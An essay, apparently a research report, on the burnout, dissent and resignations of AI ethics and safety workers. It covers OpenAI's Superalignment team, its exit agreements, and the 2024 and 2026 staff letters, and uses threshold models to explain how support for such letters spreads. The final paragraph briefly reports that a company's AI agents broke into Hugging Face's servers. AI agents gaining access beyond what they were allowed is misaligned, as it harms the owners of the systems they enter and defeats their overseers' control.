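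Finding colleagues who care about the same things also helps. One interviewee in *It's about power* found some through the staff directory and started reading and discussion groups with them. The group could not stop a launch either, but finding it made the interviewee feel much more grounded.

### What has changed

Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Over half of the review team worked at Microsoft, which has its own responsible-AI staff, but the team is quite critical of the industry.

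Studies of AI ethics work in companies have found real progress. In the earlier studies, many developers had never thought about fairness, and those who tested for it usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, regular tests and internal audits. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which partly corrects earlier targets that rewarded only shipping. Most comparisons over time involve different people at different companies, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

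Support has lagged behind awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, a complaint found in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Practitioners still describe teams with too few people, too little time and no control over their budgets. Some fear that reviews are becoming a formality. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) reports similar accounts from nine AI practitioners, who described weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed ahead of reflection.

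The new jobs may also differ from the old ones. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics-focused roles fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew rapidly. The number of ethicists may not have fallen, since it would have stayed the same if the whole field had grown a little more than sevenfold. Still, compliance officers can point to a law when a product manager resists, which ethicists often cannot do, so companies may be expanding the jobs with more authority.

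### Workload, discrimination and abuse

None of these studies measured burnout and authority in the same people, so the link between the two rests on what interviewees said and on how plausible it seems. The literature can look stronger than it is because papers cite one another. For example, *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand et al., 2023) says that the work can take a psychological toll, but it cites Heikkilä and Widder et al. for this.

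Workload is the strongest rival explanation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners widely blamed burnout on understaffing, which forced them to do work well outside their roles. Research on other occupations also supports this explanation. In 1996, Raymond Lee and Blake Ashforth pooled 61 studies of burnout and found that exhaustion was more closely related to job demands such as workload than to resources such as autonomy.

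However, the two explanations overlap. An ethics worker who spends two days a week persuading product teams to let her test their models would get most of that time back, with no new hires, if the company made testing compulsory. Lee and Ashforth also counted conflicting expectations as a demand, and a person faces these when her employer tells her to prevent harm but not to delay anything. Workload alone also doesn't explain what happened to the engineer who wanted to fix the insurance software. He became ill after his manager and client overruled him, and he did not blame long hours.

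Discrimination makes the job worse for some people. A newsletter that accompanied Heikkilä's article, reposted by the technology trade association CompTIA, says the work is especially taxing for women, people of colour and other marginalised groups, who are more likely to take such jobs. They may spend the day studying racist or sexist output and then have to defend their findings to colleagues who doubt them. Ayesha, a Black woman in the study by Ali and colleagues, said that some of the professional criticism she received reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and that she had to answer it gracefully. Several interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure as a sign of the risk they were taking. But discrimination cannot be the whole explanation, because Dave was a white man and 80 of the 115 people in the survey by Widder and colleagues were men.

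Online abuse is a weaker explanation for the burnout of whole teams, since most ethics staff are not public figures, but it can be severe for those who are. *The Verge* reported in March 2021 that Gebru had faced months of harassment on Twitter after she left Google. Mitchell's medical leave came before that dispute, although we can't rule out that she had faced abuse earlier.

Our best guess is that workload accounts for much of the exhaustion, while lack of authority accounts for more of the cynicism and the sense of achieving little. Discrimination and abuse help explain why some people suffer much more than colleagues with the same job.

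### Teams that can say no

If lack of authority contributes to distress, people who can stop a product should be less distressed. Very few ethics teams seem to have that power. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the closest example is a small minority of interviewees whose companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. Staff mostly liked this system, and some said it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. The study did not measure whether they were less burned out.

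Individuals sometimes have a veto in practice. One engineer told his manager that he would not help rush out an update to hospital software because it could endanger patients, and that the manager would have to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another respondent's company let anyone refuse to work on military projects. Such a rule can protect people from acting against their conscience, but the project continues without them.

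Hospitals are a better comparison, because doctors can order treatment and nurses usually have to carry it out. Ann Hamric and Leslie Blackhall (2007) surveyed 196 nurses and 29 doctors who cared for dying patients in 14 intensive care units, and the nurses reported more moral distress. Yet authority does not seem to protect doctors from burnout. In 2016, a group of American critical care societies cited studies in which up to 45% of intensive care doctors had severe burnout symptoms, compared with 25% to 33% of nurses. The two jobs differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a veto would relieve the strain of being overruled without reducing burnout.

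A veto could even add to the pressure, because a committee that can stop a launch is also responsible for everything it approves, and it will need enough staff to review products properly. A company that introduced compulsory review in one division first could learn a lot by surveying its ethics staff before and after the change.

### Leaving the company but not the work

People who leave often wonder whether it did any good. One contractor who turned down a job on ethical grounds told Widder and colleagues that the company hired somebody else, and that it might have been better to accept and do the work badly. Sometimes leaving has an effect. After another contractor resigned, the client cancelled the project.

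Gebru and Mitchell both stayed in the field after leaving Google. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Alex Hanna later left Google's Ethical AI team to join her there. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. In September 2024, nearly six years after her medical leave, Mitchell (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that her research still focused on ethical AI. We can't tell how typical their cases are, because both were well known and could find other places to do the work.

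Many people have fewer options. One interviewee in *It's about power* described Indian engineers on American work visas, who may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly and so take whatever work they can get. When another interviewee raised a concern while working on an aid project, the director told him that his contract protected him from being fired, but that aid was a small sector and his career in it was more or less over.

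## OpenAI in 2024: a safety team's collapse and the exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a safety team that seemed to have much more power than Google's ethics staff, who had little influence over products. One of the team's two leaders was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and the company publicly committed a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team was working on. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team. That same week, *Vox* revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to make a secret, lifelong promise not to criticise it.

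### The promise of computing power

The Superalignment team was supposed to work out how people could control superintelligence, AI systems much smarter than humans. Companies train their models partly by having people judge the answers, which stops working once the answers are too advanced for people to judge. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test it, and then use huge amounts of computing power to do much more research with it. The tests would include deliberately training some models to misbehave, to check that the team's methods caught them. Sutskever and Leike wrote that success was not guaranteed but they were optimistic, and urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment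 to join.

The plan needed a lot of chips, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to that much (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

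Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later obtained more specific figures for a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest and worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

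These figures don't show whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The team would get 20 units a year under the first reading and 5 under the second. If the company's total had grown to 300 units by early 2024, 1% to 2% would be 3 to 6 units, far short of the first reading but possibly enough for the second. OpenAI had also written that it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing use toward the promise.

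However, OpenAI does not seem to have defended itself in this way. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. We think it is fair to call the promise broken.

Office politics probably made the shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to quit. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power grew worse after that, while another said the problems had existed from the start. Both may be true. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share, and no agreed measure that a less powerful person could have used to make the case.

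Leike told *The New Yorker* that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". It presumably worked by making researchers think they were more likely to succeed. If the promised chips never arrive, a researcher's experiments become harder, and she also learns not to rely on the next promise.

### Leike's resignation

Leike announced his resignation on 15 May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever, and explained why two days later. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. But he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Yet he still hoped the company would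 change, and his closing message told OpenAI's employees that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them (Goldman, 2024).

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was moving them to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. This is a defensible approach to safety research, but it does not address Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

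### What departing employees signed

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned gradually. Employees usually think of vested equity, the part they have finished earning, as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. Many companies offer departing employees extra severance pay for signing an exit agreement. OpenAI instead threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity if they didn't sign.

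A departing OpenAI employee received a letter giving her 60 days to sign a release of legal claims against the company if she wanted to keep her vested equity. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred her from criticising the company. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, she could lose all of that equity. Kelsey Piper of *Vox*, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that the equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

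Employees also had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", according to a clause quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post. The post's writers thought another clause banned anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stopped people from taking away the company's business relationships. The writers were not lawyers and accepted that he might be right.

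Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

A few days later *Vox* published documents that made his account harder to believe. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, according to a *Vox* passage quoted by Hasnain. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

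The signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the exit terms, because executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely. In a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about what he knew (Fortune, 2025).

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI withdrew the terms. CNBC reported that the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it and removed that clause from its standard paperwork. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them. Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement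 Clauses* (2024).

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this became public. He joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022, hoping that the company would invest much more in safety as its models improved. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He later told the *New York Times* that Altman had claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people.

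Kokotajlo and his wife thought hard about the exit papers and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He also told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, although he found it hard to value. TIME puts it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have been left with at most about $350,000 without it. Kokotajlo told people who expressed concern that his family was doing fine, though not everyone in his position would have been.

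Kokotajlo had no clear result in mind. In an online discussion soon after he left, he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. He did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it, so this does not look like a decision based on expected value. He was partly paying to keep an option open and partly refusing to go along with something he thought was wrong.

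One person in the discussion wondered whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing the agreement and giving the money away. At $150,000 a year, $2 million would pay for about 13 years of a safety researcher's work. Another replied that nobody who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should hold a leading position in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of holding one. A third suggested that donors repay him, to encourage others to refuse to sign. Someone else thought the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, because a court ruling against OpenAI could protect everybody.

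Kokotajlo's refusal achieved more than he had reason to expect. *Vox* mentioned his decision in its first report, and OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week. The company also restored his equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him without charge. Kwon said his team noticed the provision about a month before the report, which was around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. His refusal may have drawn the team's attention to it, though we know of no confirmation.

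But he should not get all the credit, since Piper had also spoken to several other former employees and obtained the documents. We can't learn much from his case about how often such refusals work, because if somebody quietly gave up her equity in 2021 and nothing changed, we would probably never have heard of her.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, says he turned down almost $1 million in equity rather than sign the exit agreement. OpenAI had fired him, officially for leaking information. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it later said the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

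Other people stayed quiet for reasons that had little to do with money. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, signed the agreement but said the financial penalty never influenced her decisions. She thought the stronger pressures were ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. A company can, for example, become less interested in working with a critic or make life harder for her friends who still work there. These pressures remained after OpenAI removed the threat to equity.

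### How secrecy hides doubt

A secret agreement also keeps information from other people. When William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024 and somebody asked him why, he answered "no comment". A colleague deciding whether to stay could not have learned from that answer whether he had doubts about the company.

The confusion continued after OpenAI began to release people. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email freeing him to criticise the company. But he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he did not think he could say publicly that he was free of it. He wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may never have asked.

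One critic later wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money for a secret promise similar to those OpenAI sought. The critic knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity.

In what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, many people privately share a view but each thinks that few others do. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found an example at Princeton, where students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. The same could happen in an AI company. Suppose 40 of its 100 employees have doubts about a launch, and each would object if she knew that 20 colleagues agreed. If each has heard doubts from only three colleagues, nobody will object, although each has 39 colleagues who agree.

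Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff misjudged one another in this way. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers a simpler explanation, that most employees preferred working for a conventional start-up whose commercial success would make their equity worth millions. The mass threat to quit over Altman's dismissal is good evidence for this, but the number of signatures makes it look stronger than it is, since Aschenbrenner said that people felt pressure to sign. He declined because the staff's letter called for the board to resign without asking for an independent replacement.

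### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

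The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments did not yet supervise them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law. Lawmakers have since begun to address this gap. The letter made four requests of the companies:

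1. Do not forbid people to criticise the company over risks, or punish them for such criticism by interfering with equity they have earned.
2. Set up a way for current and former staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
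4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and because he did not want the letter to seem aimed only at OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

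### The case for staying

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the fourth request was a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but argued that AI companies had long let their staff talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers claimed a right to disclose that information on their own judgement, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose their chance to influence a launch.

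He overstated the request when he described it as giving safety staff "carte blanche." The signatories accepted that people should avoid disclosing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public, and a company could reasonably worry about that.

Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, answered him from her own experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to release something with a serious problem. Her reply also supports the case for staying, since an employee in her position can get a product changed before anyone outside has heard of it. Kokotajlo, like Leike, asked his former colleagues to keep pushing from inside.

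A story from OpenAI's early years suggests that employees' objections can work when leaders fear losing staff. According to Farrow and Marantz, executives discussed raising money by making governments compete, so that it would feel dangerous for any country not to pay. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley, who was involved, thought that Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk that the plan would cause a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the idea.

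Managers took the objection more seriously because the people making it might leave, as Hirschman would have predicted. The Superalignment researchers had much less bargaining power by 2024, because there were only about 25 of them and most of their colleagues had recently threatened to quit in support of the chief executive whose priorities Leike opposed.

We think the case for staying is strong for someone who can name a recent decision that her objections changed. It is much weaker for someone whose managers keep agreeing with her and then doing nothing, as Kokotajlo says happened to him. Either way, her departure would leave the remaining researchers with one fewer ally, as each resignation from OpenAI's safety staff did. In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months (Goldman,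 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### What the people who left did next

Most of the people who left OpenAI publicly stayed involved in AI safety. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to keep working on alignment. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Saunders testified at the same Senate hearing as Margaret Mitchell in September 2024. In April 2025 he, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Wainwright were among the 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit to oppose OpenAI's plan to remove its non-profit's control over the business. So four of the five former OpenAI employees who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name were still challenging the company ten months later. The fifth, Ziegler, had worked at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, after leaving OpenAI.

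Nearly anyone willing to sign such a letter by name is unusually committed, so we would expect many in this group to persist. They also had skills that other employers wanted, and could change jobs without giving up the work. Aschenbrenner, who did not sign the letter, went on to start an investment firm focused on AI, which shows that a person can stay strongly interested in AI while doing quite different work. The six anonymous signatories cannot be traced. A fairer test would be to follow everyone on the Superalignment team in early 2024, including those who accepted a transfer within OpenAI and those who left without a public statement.

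## The resignations and the staff letter of 2026

Staff at AI companies criticised their industry more openly in 2026 than they had in 2024. Several resigned and published their reasons, which were quite different, and not all of them were thinking mainly about extinction. Far more stayed, and over a thousand of those who stayed signed a letter asking the American government to help make it possible to slow AI development.

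### Two departures in February

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February. In his two years there, he had studied why AI models flatter their users and built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote warmly about the company in his farewell to colleagues, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He thanked them for their kindness and said he had achieved what he wanted to there.

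He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had seen the same failing in himself and in society. In a footnote he added that he had discussed this at greater length in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability, but could not share them because of confidentiality agreements.

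Sharma's letter is closer to moral distress than to moral injury, because he writes about pressure from an institution but describes no act that he regrets and no manager who betrayed him. However, he gives no example of something he thought right and could not do. If there was one, it may be in the documents. He doesn't mention exhaustion. He says he wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity", and that this meant leaving. He planned a period of silence and perhaps a poetry degree.

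Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She had spent two years there guiding safety policies and helping shape how the company built and priced its models. Her reasons are easier to assess than Sharma's because she objected to a single decision, putting ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in the *New York Times*.

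Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and in passages quoted by Futurism she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertisements can help pay for it. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* emphasizes that she did not expect OpenAI to keep its promises about how it would use such information. Kokotajlo had also lost confidence in the company, though he was worried about a much larger danger. We know of no change in OpenAI's advertising resulting from Hitzig's essay.

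Hieu Pham, who also left OpenAI, spoke publicly about his mental health. People who leave for their health are not necessarily protesting, so counting every resignation from an AI company as a safety warning overstates the number of warnings.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His post reached far more people than Sharma's letter or Hitzig's essay. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

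He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were irresponsible in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

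Coxon did not reveal any misconduct, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that what he saw as an excessive fear of OpenAI and China made it easier to justify pressing on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly says that he considered the safety work real but inadequate to the pressure on it. This was a forecast, which people outside the company could judge about as well as they could judge anyone else's.

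Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic by leaving. Staff have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. He offered this as a sign of good faith, since he no longer gained anything if Anthropic's valuation rose. The sacrifice was real, but it differed from that of Kokotajlo, who had risked equity that he had already earned and that made up most of his family's wealth. Coxon gave up only equity he had not yet earned, and he still had a stake in OpenAI.

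At Stanford University on 9 November, he called that stake "blood money" but explained that he liked money. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the stake's full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

AFP interviewed Coxon on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that can build its own successors. The reporter thought two months of attention had taken a toll on him and noticed that he occasionally stared into space. Coxon said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world than troubled by his own life. He planned to join a non-profit. He would have liked to do safety research, but he thought too little time was left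 for it and that only political action would slow the companies down.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time senior people still at Anthropic publicly supported much of what the departing researcher had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct. In the same post, he put the risk of extinction above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

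Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tended to be the most worried. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. He wrote that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would take their place.

This explains why a company might continue, but a worried employee needs a further reason to stay. Hubinger came closest to giving one when he wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

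The two men's jobs may matter more to their opposite choices than their opinions of the company do. They can agree about the risk and still both have good reasons for what they chose. Pre-training makes models more capable, so if Coxon is right about the danger, his own work was adding to it and he could stop that by leaving. The effect would be small, since Anthropic could presumably replace him. Hubinger works on the problem that he says nobody has solved, and if he left, the company would lose some of its ability to solve it.

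One weakness of the argument for staying is that it is convenient for the people who stay. They keep their salaries and equity, and can't easily tell how much that affects their judgement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that outside critics see either hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. But marketing is a less obvious explanation when an employee says his company has no plan for its central safety problem.

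People at OpenAI were also speaking freely. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. On 10 September a safety researcher, Mikita Balesni, posted that he too thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

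### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many of these people had already signed the same letter. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing such development.

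The signatories wanted the option to slow down, though they were not yet asking anyone to do so, because under competitive pressure no company or country was likely to slow down alone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind explained that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well now, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now half wished it were harder. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects these comments and the letter's full text.

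Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing it was therefore much safer than signing the "Right to Warn" letter had been in 2024, when every signatory who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. On the new letter's first day, 267 of the names, a little under a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had argued against part of the 2024 letter, signed this one, as did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned.

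The number of signatories kept growing. By September it was 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher whom Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies. That is probably too high, at least on a broad definition of staff. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the list with employee numbers on LinkedIn:

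| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Even if all 1,386 later signatories had worked at these three companies, they would have been 5.3% of the total. Wang's guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, which might be about right if she left out some staff, such as those in sales and administration. Either way, most employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or preferred not to put their names to anything.

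Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too gentle. It began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He compared this opening to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who start their joint statement by praising the commute. He also thought that phrases such as "security measures" made superintelligence sound like a problem that ordinary methods could handle. Zvi accepted that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. Soares has a point if the letter was meant to tell the public how bad the danger is, but it was better suited to showing governments and other employees how many insiders wanted a way to slow down.

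### How one signature can decide the rest

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how such numbers grow. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of other people who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 signs a letter even if nobody else has, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have signed.

If ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first signs without seeing any other names. The second then sees one name, which is enough for her, the third sees two, and this continues until all ten have signed. If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee would still sign, but everyone else would need to see at least two names, so the letter would end with one signature.

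In general, let *N*(*k*) be the number of people whose threshold is *k* or less. When *k* people have signed, *N*(*k*) are willing to have their names on the letter, so signing continues while *N*(*k*) is greater than *k* and stops at the first *k* where the two are equal. For the original ten, *N*(*k*) is one more than *k* until everyone has signed. After the change, *N*(1) is 1, so signing stops after one person.

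The two groups are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 4.5 and 4.6, and a survey of how worried the employees were might find no difference. A manager who saw ten signatures in one office and one in the other would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second office was content.

An employee can make the same mistake about her own signature. Suppose she is one of the two people in the second group with a threshold of 2. She sees one name and decides that adding hers would be futile. But if she signed anyway, the other person with a threshold of 2 would see two names and sign, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until the remaining eight had all signed. When she judges that speaking up is pointless, she is partly guessing at other people's thresholds, usually with very little information.

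The model does not imply that speaking up will normally succeed. If each of the ten employees had a threshold drawn at random from 0 to 9, all ten would sign about 24% of the time. About 35% of the time, nobody would sign because nobody would have a threshold of 0. In the remaining cases, some but not all would sign. The last person to sign adds only one name, however brave she is. The model does show that the effect of one signature can range from nothing to nearly everything, and that a low turnout on one attempt is poor evidence about the next.

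Real employees don't follow the model exactly. They pay more attention to a respected colleague than to a stranger, and their thresholds depend on what the letter says and how risky it is to sign. Organisers can lower thresholds by moderating the wording, allowing anonymous signatures or recruiting senior people early. "Pacing the Frontier" had all of these advantages. In an earlier letter about military uses of AI, staff at Google and OpenAI expressed a similar idea, writing that the government's attempt to divide the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

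However, we can't tell whether signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" spread in this way. About 82% of the signatories in Wang's count had signed by launch day, before most people could see the public list. Some may have known which colleagues were signing, but others may have agreed with the letter and signed regardless of who else had.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The threshold for speaking out can also rise. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July.

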